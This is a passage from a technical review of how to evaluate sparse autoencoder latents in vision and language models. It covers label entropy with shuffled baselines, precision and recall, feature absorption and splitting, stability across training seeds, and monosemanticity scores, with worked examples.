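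With two firings the evidence is much weaker. The chance that both fall in the same class is one in 1,000, so if each of the 49,152 latents in Lim and colleagues' SAE had fired twice at random, about 49 would have had an entropy of zero. The shuffle also has to move the labels of whole images, because patches of the same image share a label. A latent that fires on 30 patches of one image of a hen has only one independent firing.

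A third option is to correct the entropy itself. Small samples give entropies that are too low on average, and the Miller–Madow correction adds (*m* − 1)/(2*n*), where *m* is the number of classes with at least one firing and *n* is the number of firings. It works well when firings greatly outnumber classes. With 1,000 random firings on 1,000 classes, the true effective number is 1,000, but the estimate is about 560 before the correction and about 770 after it. For the feature that fired once on each of five classes, the correction raises the effective number only from 5 to 7.5, so it cannot replace a shuffle for rare features.

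### From rate and entropy to recall

Two further quantities describe a feature as a detector of a class. Its precision is the share of its firings that fall in the class, which is $q_c$. Its recall is the fraction of the class on which it fires, which is $r_c$. Rearranging the formula for $q_c$ relates the two:

$$r_c = C p\, q_c$$

For the class with the most firings, recall is therefore *Cp* times that class's share of the firings. With 1,000 classes, a latent that fires only on hens, at a rate of 0.01%, fires on a tenth of the hens. It would fire on all of them at a rate of 0.1%.

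We can estimate recall when a paper reports only rate and entropy, as long as the entropy is computed from counts of firings. The top class's share of firings is at least 1 divided by the effective number of classes, so recall on that class is at least *Cp* divided by the effective number, and at most *Cp*. For example, a latent with a rate of 0.05% and an effective number of 1.25 fires on between 40% and 50% of its top class.

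The following table describes four invented features on the dataset of 100,000 images, with 100 in each class. The class detector fires on 90 images of hens and on one image from each of 10 other classes. The partial detector fires on nine images of hens and one other image. The broad feature fires on 40% of the images in each of 50 classes, and the noisy feature fires on one image from each of five classes.

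| Feature | Firings | Rate | Entropy (nats) | Entropy after shuffling | Effective classes | Recall on top class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class detector | 100 | 0.1% | 0.56 | 4.5 | 1.7 | 90% |
| Partial detector | 10 | 0.01% | 0.33 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 9% |
| Broad feature | 2,000 | 2% | 3.91 | 6.6 | 50 | 40% |
| Rare noisy feature | 5 | 0.005% | 1.61 | 1.6 | 5 | 1% |

The partial detector has a lower entropy than the class detector even though it misses 91 of the 100 hens, so ranking latents by entropy alone would favor it. Such features can arise through absorption, in which a more specific latent fires in place of a general one on some inputs. The noisy feature also has a fairly low entropy, but shuffling the labels does not change it. The broad feature has the highest entropy of the four, but shuffling the labels changes its entropy far more than the noisy feature's, so its firing clearly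 depends on the classes. We can't tell from the table whether it responds to one concept or several.

### Pointwise mutual information

Another way to score a feature against a single class is pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often the two occur together with how often they would if they were independent:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(c) = \ln \frac{P(\text{fires and } c)}{P(\text{fires})\,P(c)} = \ln \frac{r_c}{p} = \ln (C q_c)$$

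A PMI of zero means that the feature fires on the class at its usual rate. Because the activation rate *p* is in the denominator and $r_c$ is at most 1, PMI cannot exceed −ln *p*. A feature that fires on 10% of images can fire on a class at most ten times as often as usual, so its PMI with any class is at most 2.30 nats. For a feature that fires on 0.1% of images, the limit is 6.91 nats.

PMI thus favours rare features, and it has the same value for the class detector and the partial detector in the table, because 90% of each detector's firings are on hens. Dividing PMI by −ln *P*(fires and *c*) gives normalised PMI, which is 1 when the feature fires on every image of the class and no others.

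| Feature | PMI with top class (nats) | Normalised PMI | Rate × average PMI (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class detector | 6.80 | 0.97 | 0.0064 |
| Partial detector | 6.80 | 0.73 | 0.0007 |
| Broad feature | 3.00 | 0.38 | 0.0599 |
| Rare noisy feature | 5.30 | 0.46 | 0.0003 |

Normalising separates the two detectors but still ranks the noisy feature above the broad one, because the noisy feature fires so few times that a single firing on a class gives that class a fifth of the total. The score therefore needs the same shuffled baseline as entropy.

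The last column connects PMI to the measures in the previous section. Averaging a feature's PMI over all its firings gives ln *C* − *H*, which contains the same information as the label entropy. Multiplying this average by the activation rate gives the part of the mutual information that comes from the feature's firing. (The rest comes from the inputs where it doesn't fire, and is usually small for a rare feature.) This product ranks the noisy feature last, but it also ranks the broad feature well above the class detector. So a search for class detectors has to use precision and recall directly rather than any one of these scores.

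### The cluster of very rare latents

On a dataset with 1,000 classes, a detector of a single class must have a low activation rate. But a low rate alone does not make a latent likely to be a detector, because the SAEs researchers have examined contain many rare latents that detect nothing recognisable.

Fry trained an SAE on the vector that CLIP uses to summarize a whole image. Its latents formed two clusters in a plot of activation rate, mean activation and label entropy. Almost all were in the cluster with low rates and weak activations. The latents in this cluster had high label entropy, as if they fired on images at random, and their encoder directions were nearly identical.

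In an SAE, the encoder direction and a constant determine when a latent activates. If thousands of latents share a direction and differ mainly in their constants, an input far enough along that direction will activate most of them together. Fry trained a smaller SAE with 16,384 latents in which only about 26 were active on an average image, yet one image activated 6,458. These latents should therefore not count as thousands of separate features.

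Language models have the same cluster. *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* describes an SAE with 16,384 latents, trained on a one-layer language model. About 60% of the latents fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. Nearly all of these (97.5%) had an encoder direction with a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the group's average, and a single input activated 95% of them. Their decoder directions, which determine what a latent adds to the reconstruction, were quite different from one another. Removing the whole group only reduced the share of the model's performance that the SAE preserved from 92% to 91%.

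Fry suggested that ImageNet is too narrow a dataset to need so many latents. If that were the main cause, a smaller SAE should have had a much smaller cluster, but the results with a quarter as many latents were very similar. A reader of the language-model replication suggested instead that the latents are dying. The sparsity penalty pushes a latent that doesn't help the reconstruction to fire less, and training can only adjust its encoder when it fires, so the encoder changes more slowly as the latent fires less often. The best direction for a latent that should almost never fire depends on the data as a whole, so all the dying latents move towards the same direction. This would explain why the encoder directions agree, why the decoder directions don't, and why nobody could work out what the latents meant.

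The explanation fits most of the evidence. However, dying latents should fire less and less often, and in the replication many fired more often late in training, going from less than one token in 100,000 to between one in 30,000 and one in 10,000. A second SAE with a different random starting point also found almost the same shared direction, which suggests that the direction depends on the language model and its data as well as on chance in the SAE's training. The size of the cluster varies with the training method. Anthropic's original SAE had only 7% of its latents in this range, with another 4% completely dead.

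### Mean activation as a third statistic

Lim and colleagues made a similar plot for their patch-based SAE, with the logarithm of the activation rate on one axis, the logarithm of the mean activation on the other, and colour showing label entropy. The mean covers only the images on which the latent is active. The plot has two large clusters, one of latents that activate rarely and weakly and one of latents that activate often and strongly, with a small cluster between them.

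Many of the rare, weak latents had high label entropy, and the researchers could not interpret them. They found more interpretable latents in the frequent, strong cluster, where low entropy tended to indicate a specific class and higher entropy a style that the images shared. Most of the rare latents in this SAE were not class-specific, so a low activation rate did not single out the ones that were. A latent's activation strength was a better clue to whether its entropy was informative.

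Lim and colleagues also found two clusters when they trained an SAE on the summary vector alone, as Fry had done, so including the patches did not cause the split. Adding the patches made the strong cluster denser. It also raised the number of active latents from about 25 to about 149, so the rates in the two plots are not directly comparable.

Weak activations are a warning that a latent's concept may be missing from a dataset. They also looked up the top images in several datasets for a latent that responds to hockey and skating. In collections of flowers and of pets, the latent's mean activation was low and its top images had no clear connection to hockey. In a collection of food pictures, the mean activation was higher, and the top images included one with a hockey game in the background and one of a game character on roller skates. Every dataset has top images for every latent, even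 when the concept is missing. In that case, the label entropy describes the images nearest to the concept, which have little to do with it.

*Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-Language Model Embedding Spaces* provides similar evidence. To test whether SAEs find the same latents each time, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE with 4,096 latents five times with different random seeds. The stability score was 0.16 across all latents, but 0.92 for the 512 with the most "energy" in each run, meaning those that contributed most to the reconstruction. The paper attributes the apparent instability of SAEs to rare latents with low energy.

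However, stability between seeds doesn't prove that a direction is meaningful. In the language-model replication, the very rare latents shared a direction that had a cosine similarity of 0.96 between seeds, but nobody could interpret it. Mean activation separates groups of latents that can look alike by rate and entropy, although Lim and colleagues point out that a high value doesn't guarantee a clear concept. For example, a weak latent that has fired on five unrelated images may have the same entropy as a strong one that has fired on images from five related classes.

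Mean activations are comparable between latents only if their decoder directions have the same length, so it is safer to multiply each mean activation by the length of the latent's decoder direction. These statistics describe when and how strongly a latent fires, but they don't measure its effect on the model's predictions. Lim and colleagues tested that effect separately by switching latents off.

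### Rate and token entropy in language models

Dense latents, at the other end of the scale, are active on more than 10% or even 50% of tokens. Researchers had disagreed about whether these latents were meaningful or just artefacts of training. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) argues that they are meaningful and sorts them into types, one of which tracks a token's position in the text. A latent of this type may fire on almost any word and so have very high token entropy, even though it tracks a simple concept such as "near the start of the text". Its entropy is high because token identities are the wrong labels for that concept.

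Frequent latents are not always easy to explain. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) concerns a model that predicts protein structure. The study first compared stable and unstable latents with the same activation frequency and found no difference in interpretability. But the matching had selected latents from a high-frequency band in which almost none were clearly interpretable, stable or not. The study then sampled latents from the 20th to the 60th percentile of frequency and tested whether an intruder could be picked out from a set of five examples. Of the 141 latents scored, 61 did better than chance. Matching for rate is a sensible precaution, but it can confine a comparison to a range with too few interpretable latents to show a difference.

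*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) reports figures that combine activation rate and token entropy. To save storage, Mendoza-Smith limited each decoder direction to *d* non-zero entries out of 512. The SAEs had 4,096 latents, of which 64 were active on each token, so the average latent was active on 1.6% of tokens. The underlying model was Pythia-70M, a small language model, and the test text had 128,000 tokens.

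Mendoza-Smith compared each latent with those of an ordinary dense SAE. The score for each pair was the number of tokens on which both fired, divided by the number on which at least one did. A latent was "novel" if its best match scored below 0.1 and "shared" if it scored above 0.5. The table gives the medians for each group.

| *d* | Rate, novel | Rate, shared | Token entropy, novel (bits) | Token entropy, shared (bits) | Number shared |
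|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.82% | 2.51% | 7.90 | 7.72 | 22 |
| 30 | 0.96% | 3.18% | 7.97 | 7.90 | 20 |
| 50 | 0.86% | 32.51% | 7.87 | 10.31 | 20 |
| 100 | 0.86% | 3.15% | 7.90 | 7.06 | 34 |
| 200 | 0.84% | 2.82% | 7.77 | 6.78 | 57 |

The novel latents fired less often than the shared ones at every setting, but had a higher token entropy at four of the five. The exception was *d* = 50, where a group of shared latents fired on a third of all tokens and had an entropy close to that of the text as a whole. The novel latents' median entropy of about 7.9 bits is equivalent to roughly 240 equally common tokens, so they were rare without being specific to a few words, much like the rare latents in the vision SAEs.

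The comparison is weaker than it looks. Each setting had only 20 to 57 shared latents, against at least 2,459 novel ones, so a few unusual latents could change the shared group's medians. The method of matching also favours frequent latents. Two latents that each fire at random on a third of tokens would have an overlap of 0.19, too high to count as novel, while two that each fire on 1% would have an overlap of 0.005. Mendoza-Smith checked for this by replacing each latent's firings with random sets of the same size. At *d* = 7, 97% of the random sets counted as novel, compared with 85% of the real latents, so rare firing accounts for much of the novelty.

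The entropies need a similar check. A typical novel latent fired on about 1,050 tokens, which limits its entropy to about 10 bits. A latent that fired at random would have an entropy below that limit, because common tokens would repeat. The observed 7.9 bits may therefore be closer to chance than it appears. Shuffling the tokens among positions would show how close it is to chance.

Mendoza-Smith also had two language models rate the coherence of 25 latents from each of three SAEs on a scale of 1 to 5. The three samples had the same mix of rarer and more frequent latents. The ordinary SAE scored 3.59, the one with *d* = 200 scored 3.72, and the one with *d* = 7 scored 2.83. The median token entropy of novel latents differed by only 0.13 bits between the *d* = 200 and *d* = 7 SAEs. Not all the rated latents were novel, but most latents in both SAEs were, so token entropy evidently did not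 capture most of the difference in coherence that appeared in both judges' ratings.

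## When a narrow feature detects its class and when it catches only part of it

Label entropy is calculated only from inputs that activate the feature, so a feature with an entropy of zero can still have very low recall. Looking at the feature's top images doesn't help, because they can't include the images it missed. Finding the misses requires checking members of the class for ones that don't activate the feature.

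A feature with low recall may respond to a narrower concept than its label, or it may respond to the labeled concept but miss some instances of it. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* describes a latent that fires on histidine, one of the 20 amino acids that make up proteins. The latent fired on at most 18% of histidines, so it is a poor detector of histidine. However, it fired 114 times as often as expected on histidines in a sequence of three amino acids that occurs in enzymes called kinases. It caught 9 of the 23 such sequences in the data, and in the proteins that contained one it fired on no other histidine. The narrower concept explains why the latent does not fire on most histidines, but not why it missed the other 14 sequences.

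Papers often combine precision and recall into their harmonic mean, the F1 score. A feature with an F1 of 0.81 may have precision and recall of 0.81 each, or perfect precision and a recall of 0.68. In the second case, the feature never fires outside its class but misses 32% of it, so reporting precision and recall separately is more informative.

### Feature splitting

A latent can have low recall because other latents cover the rest of its class. In feature splitting, one latent in a small SAE corresponds to several more specific latents in a wider one. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes an example from the SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, where the smallest had one latent for San Francisco, the next had two, and the largest had eleven.

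In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found two latents for the letter L in an SAE trained on Gemma-2-2B, one that responded to words starting with a lowercase "l" and one that responded to words starting with a capital. Each detects only some of the words that start with the letter, but may detect its own half well. To look for such splits, they trained a classifier on the single most useful latent, then on the best two, and so on. They counted a split when an additional latent raised the F1 score by more than 0.03. Adding the second latent raised the score sharply for L but hardly changed it for N.

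The parts of a split concept are not always easy to tell apart. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* examines five coffee latents from one SAE, each with its own description. All five responded to every kind of coffee term, and none responded clearly more strongly to the terms that fitted its description. The descriptions therefore did not show which part of the concept each latent covered.

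### Feature absorption

In absorption, a less orderly kind of splitting, a general latent stops firing on some inputs because a more specific latent fires there and also supplies the general latent's direction. The general latent's top examples don't show these gaps.

Chanin and colleagues studied absorption by having models name a word's first letter, a task with unambiguous answers. Their prompts listed several words with their first letters, then a new word whose first letter the model had to supply. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier applied directly to the model's activations, and found the SAE latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's. Most of the SAEs came from Gemma Scope, a public collection that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models.

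No SAE's latents matched the probes at detecting first letters. The first-letter latents tended to have high precision and low recall when few latents were active per token, and the reverse when many were. One latent for words starting with S had an F1 of 0.81 but did not fire on "short", even though the model could spell the word and the probe classified it correctly. A latent for the word "short" fired instead.

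The researchers switched off the "short" latent to test whether it also carried the first letter. This lowered the model's preference for S far more than switching off any other latent. The "short" latent's direction was only about a fifth as similar to the probe as the main latent's, but the latent fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed about as much of the "starts with S" direction. When they removed that component from its direction and repeated the test, the effect disappeared. The "short" latent was evidently representing the word's first letter in place of the main latent.

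To measure absorption more broadly, they looked for words the probe classified correctly but all the latents for the letter missed. They counted a case of absorption when another latent pointed at least slightly in the probe's direction and had by far the largest effect on the answer. The absorption rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of words the probe correctly assigned to the letter. Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, at higher rates in wider and sparser SAEs. These rates are probably underestimates, because the measure excludes cases in which several latents absorb the letter together or the main latent fires weakly.

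### Why the sparsity penalty rewards absorption

A small example shows why training produces these gaps. Suppose 10% of images show a dog, and a fifth of those dogs are terriers. The network represents "dog" by a direction *g* and "terrier" by a perpendicular direction *t*, both of length 1. A terrier's activation vector is *g* + *t*, and any other dog's is *g*.

An SAE could give each concept its own latent, with *g* and *t* as both encoder and decoder directions. With absorption, the dog latent's encoder direction becomes *g* − *t* and the terrier latent's decoder direction becomes *g* + *t*. On a terrier, the dog latent's value is now

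$$(g - t)\cdot(g + t) = 1 - 1 = 0$$

and the terrier latent supplies both directions by itself.

| Image | Share of images | Dog and terrier latents, separate | Dog and terrier latents, with absorption | Rebuilt vector in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrier | 2% | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | *g* + *t* |
| Other dog | 8% | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | *g* |
| No dog | 90% | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Both SAEs rebuild every vector perfectly, so only the sparsity penalty distinguishes them. The activations add up to 0.12 per image on average when the latents are separate (0.02 × 2 + 0.08 × 1), but only 0.10 with absorption. Chanin and colleagues prove more generally that whenever one concept occurs only together with another, the sum of the activations falls steadily as absorption increases. Their proof leaves out the length of the decoder directions, which some penalties include. Including it here raises the penalty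 with absorption to 0.108, because *g* + *t* has length √2, but this is still lower than the 0.12 for separate latents.

With absorption, the dog latent has a precision of 100% and a recall of 80%. If all dogs share one label, the latent's label entropy is zero whether or not it misses some dogs. If the dogs come from ten equally common breeds, two of them terriers, and each breed has its own label, missing the terriers lowers the effective number of classes from 10 to 8, which would make the latent look more selective.

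Absorption can be partial. In an experiment with artificial data, Chanin and colleagues let the strength of the general concept vary. When the specific concept was also present, the general latent's activation was 0.22 instead of 1, and it was zero if the general concept was weaker than usual. Whether such a latent misses examples of its class depends on the threshold for counting it as active.

Peng and colleagues' theory predicts that general concepts which split at intermediate widths will return in sufficiently large SAEs, provided that the number of active latents is well chosen. They therefore dispute that wider SAEs will lose more and more of their general latents, as might be expected if absorption becomes more common with width. They tested the theory on hierarchies of word prefixes, places and species, and at every level recovered the concepts best with about 65,000 or 131,000 latents.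 In some cases, a general concept became harder to recover as the SAE grew and then easier again.

Part of the disagreement may come from how each study treats sparsity. The theory limits the number of active latents rather than penalising each activation. If the limit leaves room for both the dog latent and the terrier latent, silencing one has no benefit. But Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in top-k SAEs, which have such a limit, so a limit alone does not prevent it. The two studies used different models, and it remains unclear whether greater width eventually eliminates absorption in ordinary language models.

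### Testing a latent on new inputs

Measuring recall requires a list of class members, which is easy to get for first letters but not for most of the concepts that latents seem to represent. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) avoided this problem in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* by generating new examples. They gave a language model 15 short texts on which a latent fires and asked it for ten similar ones. The latent's sensitivity is the fraction of the new texts on which it fires. The prompt contains no description of the latent, so a bad description cannot lower the score.

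In the test on a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million latents, 82 of the 1,347 latents with high interpretability scores fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. Human judges, who didn't know where each text came from, examined 62 new texts that had failed to activate their latents. They rated 79% of these indistinguishable from the original examples, compared with 83% for real activating texts. The failures were therefore mostly due to the latents rather than the generator.

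The 82 latents are only 6% of the interpretable ones, and their scores are rough estimates because each is based on ten texts. A latent that fires on 70% of suitable texts would score 0.5 or lower about 15% of the time, so some of the 82 may have scored low by chance. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the 23 with the lowest scores.

Wider SAEs had lower sensitivity on average. It was between 0.92 and 0.94 in the Gemma Scope SAEs with 65,000 latents, and between 0.85 and 0.87 in those with a million. Tian and colleagues found the same trend after controlling for firing frequency. Their test excluded latents that fired fewer than 15 times in two million tokens, and those that often stopped firing when they shortened the latents' examples. This removed 51% of latents at the smaller width and 79% at the larger, so the averages describe only the more frequent and simpler latents.

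A latent can have high sensitivity despite absorption. If a dog latent never fires on terriers, its examples contain no terriers, and texts written to imitate them may not either, so the latent could score 1 while missing every terrier. Sensitivity measures recall for the concept that the examples suggest, which may be narrower than the concept a researcher has in mind.

### Latents that do not reappear

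Some narrow latents may be specific to a single training run. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 top-k SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations, changing only the random initial weights. For each of the 16,384 latents in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a latent with a similar decoder direction (a cosine of at least 0.7). About 52% of the latents were stable, meaning they had a match in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% were unstable, with a match in at most 5%.

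The unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. Both rates are far above the 0.01% that marks the rare, noisy cluster in other SAEs, so latents can be unstable without being extremely rare.

Token entropy did not separate stable from unstable latents, since both groups contained many with low entropy and many with high entropy. The unstable latents responded to features of text ranging from punctuation to word fragments, such as "Tro" at the start of a word. The stable ones responded to anything from single words and close synonyms to concepts that many different words can express. A latent for a fragment and a latent for a word can have the same low entropy, but only the latent for the word is likely to appear again in another run.

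Stable latents were also easier to explain. In an automatic test, a language model wrote an explanation of each latent, then used it to predict which held-out texts would activate the latent. Stable latents were about 4.5 times as likely as unstable ones to get a perfect score. However, each test used 12 texts that activated the latent and only two random texts. An evaluator that always predicted activation would score 0.86 if neither random text activated the latent. Two random texts will also rarely contain the concept, so the test is poor at finding inputs that fit the explanation but don't activate the latent.

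High explanation scores are also weak evidence because SAE latents can get them even when the underlying model has random weights. Gerasimov and colleagues found this with GPT-2, but very few of the latents reappeared in other training runs, so checking stability revealed a problem that was not apparent from the explanations.

Even so, the directions of unstable latents lay in a similar region of activation space from run to run, so these latents are not simply noise. That region had fewer dimensions than the one spanned by stable latents. Many sets of directions can describe such a region about equally well, so the initial weights may determine which set training produces.

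Comparing decoder directions is also an indirect way to compare detectors. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) proves that two latents can have identical decoder directions and never fire on the same input, or have perpendicular directions and always fire together. For example, a dog latent could point in the same direction in every run but miss terriers in one and spaniels in another. A test of whether a class detector is reproducible should therefore compare the inputs that activate it as well as its direction.

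Discarding every unstable latent would be a mistake. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* tested a stability cut-off that would have removed the latent for the three-amino-acid sequence and four latents for sites where proteins bind zinc, even though independent annotations of the proteins supported all five. The study also found no sign that these latents came from a region shared between runs, although five is a small sample.

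Top examples are therefore not enough to judge a rare latent with low entropy, since it may respond to a fragment that another training run would divide differently. We have so far learned little about such latents from sensitivity tests, because Tian and colleagues excluded the rarest ones. The independent labels in the protein study were better evidence, since they showed both what the latent detected and how much it missed.

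### Covering a class with a group

Low recall matters less if several partial detectors can cover the class together. A group fires when at least one of its members does, so its recall depends on how much the members overlap, and its precision falls as their false alarms accumulate. For example, if each latent fires on nine of 100 hens and on one other image, and every false alarm is on a different image, then each latent added to the group detects at most nine more hens and adds one false alarm.

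| How the latents divide the hens | Latents | Hens covered | False alarms | Group precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No overlap | 11 | 99 | 11 | 90% |
| Independently at random | 11 | 65 | 11 | 85% |
| Independently at random | 32 | 95 | 32 | 75% |
| All fire on the same nine | 11 | 9 | 11 | 45% |

Each latent in the table has 90% precision and 9% recall, so their individual scores are not enough to judge them as a group.

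Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, looked for groups of this kind in an SAE trained on Meta's language model Llama 3 8B. Their classes were 17 parts of speech, such as nouns and determiners. For each one, they trained a classifier on the latents and ranked the latents by how strongly they counted towards that part of speech. They then took just enough of the top-ranked latents for 95% of the class to activate at least one of them. No part of speech corresponded to a single latent, and the groups varied considerably in size. The groups still covered their classes on held-out text, but those for related parts of speech overlapped.

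A large enough group of latents can reach 95% coverage by chance. Suppose we pick 500 latents that have nothing to do with nouns and that each fire independently on 0.18% of tokens. At least one of them would be active on 59% of nouns and 59% of all other tokens. A single latent that fires on nearly every token would reach 95% alone. Bondielli and colleagues therefore also measured how often each group fired on the other parts of speech. A group of random latents with the same activation rates would be another useful comparison.

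Latents in a group can also fail to activate when several concepts occur together. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) uses simulated concepts to compare the latents active on a combined input with those active on each concept alone. Combining concepts seldom activated unexpected latents, but some expected ones stopped firing. The effect was mild in this simple setting, with scores mostly between 0.8 and 1. Anyone who chose a group using pictures of single animals should still test it on crowded scenes before relying on it.

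It also matters which members of the class the group misses. If one breed makes up 5% of all dogs, a group that misses every dog of that breed and no others has a recall of 95%, the same as a group that misses 5% of dogs scattered across all breeds. Calculating recall separately for each breed would distinguish the two groups and also reveal the gaps that absorption leaves.

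## When a broad feature carries one shared concept and when it mixes several

One latent in Fry's SAE appears to respond to Italy. Its top images include Italian writing, several ambulances and a photograph of a dog with a watermark showing a web address that ends in ".it". Another latent responds to the 1950s, and another to the television series *Doctor Who*, whose top images include a penguin wearing a scarf from the series. ImageNet has no classes for countries, decades or television series, so these latents activate across many classes and have high label entropy, even though each seems to have a single concept.

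A neuron can also have high entropy because it mixes unrelated concepts. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach et al.) shows a CLIP neuron that fires for objects ranging from cellphones to rulers. Fry examined the top images for the neurons that write to the layer his SAE reads, and found that each neuron typically combined three or four unrelated things. Such a neuron could have the same class shares as the Italy latent.

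The labels "Italy" and "the 1950s" are only hypotheses, because they come from top images alone. For four other latents, Fry also generated images that activate the latent strongly. The image generated for the tennis latent contained the letters "ATP", the initials of the Association of Tennis Professionals, which is good evidence that tennis is the right description.

### Two latents for birds

Firing rates for each class show more about a latent than its top images do. *Beyond Interpretability* reports these rates for the gull latent and the head-and-throat latent in an SAE trained on CUB-200, a collection of photographs of 200 kinds of bird. The table lists the classes on which each latent fired most often, with about 30 images per class.

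| Gull latent | Fires on | Head-and-throat latent | Fires on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western gull | 97% | Ringed kingfisher | 60% |
| Glaucous-winged gull | 97% | White-breasted kingfisher | 40% |
| Heermann's gull | 93% | Belted kingfisher | 30% |
| California gull | 90% | Scissor-tailed flycatcher | 23% |
| Herring gull | 83% | Green kingfisher | 17% |
| Ivory gull | 77% | Laysan albatross | 13% |
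| Mallard | 77% | Pelagic cormorant | 13% |
| Least tern | 77% | Frigatebird | 10% |
| Red-legged kittiwake | 74% | Boat-tailed grackle | 10% |
| Ring-billed gull | 70% | | |

If we count only these classes, the effective number of classes is 9.9 for the gull latent and 7.4 for the head-and-throat latent. The gull latent therefore looks broader, although Chatzoudis and colleagues present the head-and-throat latent as the one that crosses unrelated classes. The order could reverse if we counted all 200 classes, because a latent's entropy rises a lot if it also fires on one image in each of 100 other classes.

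The gull latent fired on mallards, which are ducks, as often as on ivory gulls. It also fired on about half of the horned puffins and 40% of the white pelicans. Its concept may be wider than gulls and terns, or it may respond partly to something else in the pictures, such as water.

### Comparing the activating images with each other

Pach and colleagues' monosemanticity score (MS) needs no class labels. It measures how similar a feature's activating images are to each other. An image encoder, which is a separate pretrained network, turns each picture into a vector, and $s_{nm}$ is the cosine similarity of the vectors for images *n* and *m*. The feature's activations are then rescaled so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1, which gives each image a weight $a_n$. The score is the average similarity of all pairs of different images, weighted by the product of their activations:

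$$\mathrm{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n \neq m} a_n a_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n \neq m} a_n a_m}$$

(The published formula divides by the number of pairs instead of the sum of the weights. With that divisor, a latent that fired on 50 identical images out of 50,000 would score about one in a million. The paper describes a weighted average and reports scores up to 1.00, so the version above must be the one intended.)

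In the CLIP model's last layer, raw neurons had an average MS of 0.01, while the latents of SAEs trained on that layer averaged between 0.12 and 0.23. To compare the score with human judgment, Pach and colleagues showed people the top 16 images for each of two features and asked which set looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". They collected three answers for each of 1,000 pairs, and the majority agreed with the score 79% of the time. Agreement was only 56% when the two features' scores differed by less than 0.1, and above 90% when they differed the most.

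The question these people were asked is part of the difficulty. Koala close-ups look more alike than Italian scenes do, but that does not make "koala" more of a single concept than "Italy". Suppose a mixed latent fires equally on cellphones and rulers, with a similarity of 0.8 between pictures of the same object and zero between a phone and a ruler. Half of the pairs show the same object, so the latent's MS is about 0.4. If any two of the Italy latent's pictures have a similarity of 0.2, its MS is 0.2, about half that of the mixed latent.

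The same bias appears in a hierarchy of real concepts. Pach and colleagues trained a Matryoshka SAE, which learns nested groups of latents from general to specific, on photographs of plants, animals and other organisms. The average MS rose from 0.06 in the most general group to 0.24 in the most specific. A latent for a branch of the animal kingdom may be coherent and still score close to the level of raw neurons.

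MS also depends on the image encoder. The same raw neurons averaged 0.01 with DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone, and 0.48 with a version of CLIP. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* explains that this happens because CLIP's vectors all point in roughly similar directions. In that study, the average similarity of two images was 0.52 for the CLIP model and 0.07 for DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2. An MS of 0.5 is therefore unremarkable with CLIP, though it would be remarkable with DINOv2.

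Subtracting the score of a feature that fires equally on every image removes this difference in level, but the encoders may still differ in which images they represent as similar. For example, an encoder trained with captions might place two Italian scenes closer together than one trained only on images.

Even the low scores of raw neurons should be interpreted cautiously. With DINOv2, the best and worst raw neurons in every layer tested had an MS of 0.01, so the score barely distinguished between neurons. The rescaling probably explains this. It gives zero weight only to the image with the lowest activation, so if a neuron activates somewhat on every image, most images get a middling weight. The neuron's MS is then close to the average similarity of all images, even if the images that activate it most strongly are very similar. Latents avoid this problem because they are zero on most images.

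Sparsity can also raise MS without much learning. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares trained SAEs with a baseline whose decoder stayed frozen during training, using vectors that summarize satellite images of places on Earth. After subtracting the MS of a feature that fires equally everywhere from both scores, the baseline reached 83% to 87% of the trained SAEs' MS. Untrained decoder directions can evidently pick out fairly similar images, so a high MS means little without such a comparison.

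*Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* proposes a score that needs neither labels nor an image encoder. It describes each image *n* by the set $B_n$ of latents that are active on it, each above its own average. The similarity of two images is the size of the overlap between their sets, divided by the number of latents in either:

$$T_{nm} = \frac{|B_n \cap B_m|}{|B_n \cup B_m|}$$

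A latent's Tversky score is the average of $T_{nm}$ over pairs of images that activate it. Its correlation with MS was above 0.75 in most of the SAEs trained on DINOv3, but the rankings from the two scores sometimes differed even in clear cases. One latent mixed islands with musical instruments, and another mixed animals, textures, boats and food. Both had an MS of about 0.3. The second latent was more mixed but had a slightly higher MS, while its Tversky score was lower, at 0.05 compared with 0.12 for the first.

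The Tversky score doesn't use an encoder that could inflate it, but it is still higher when a feature's inputs share a context. A latent for birds' wings scores well because beaks and feathers usually appear in the same pictures. A latent for yellow would score low because it activates on lemons and school buses, which have little else in common. Both scores are good for finding features with uniform inputs, but neither distinguishes a single concept that occurs in varied settings from a mixture of concepts.

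### Writing several descriptions of one feature

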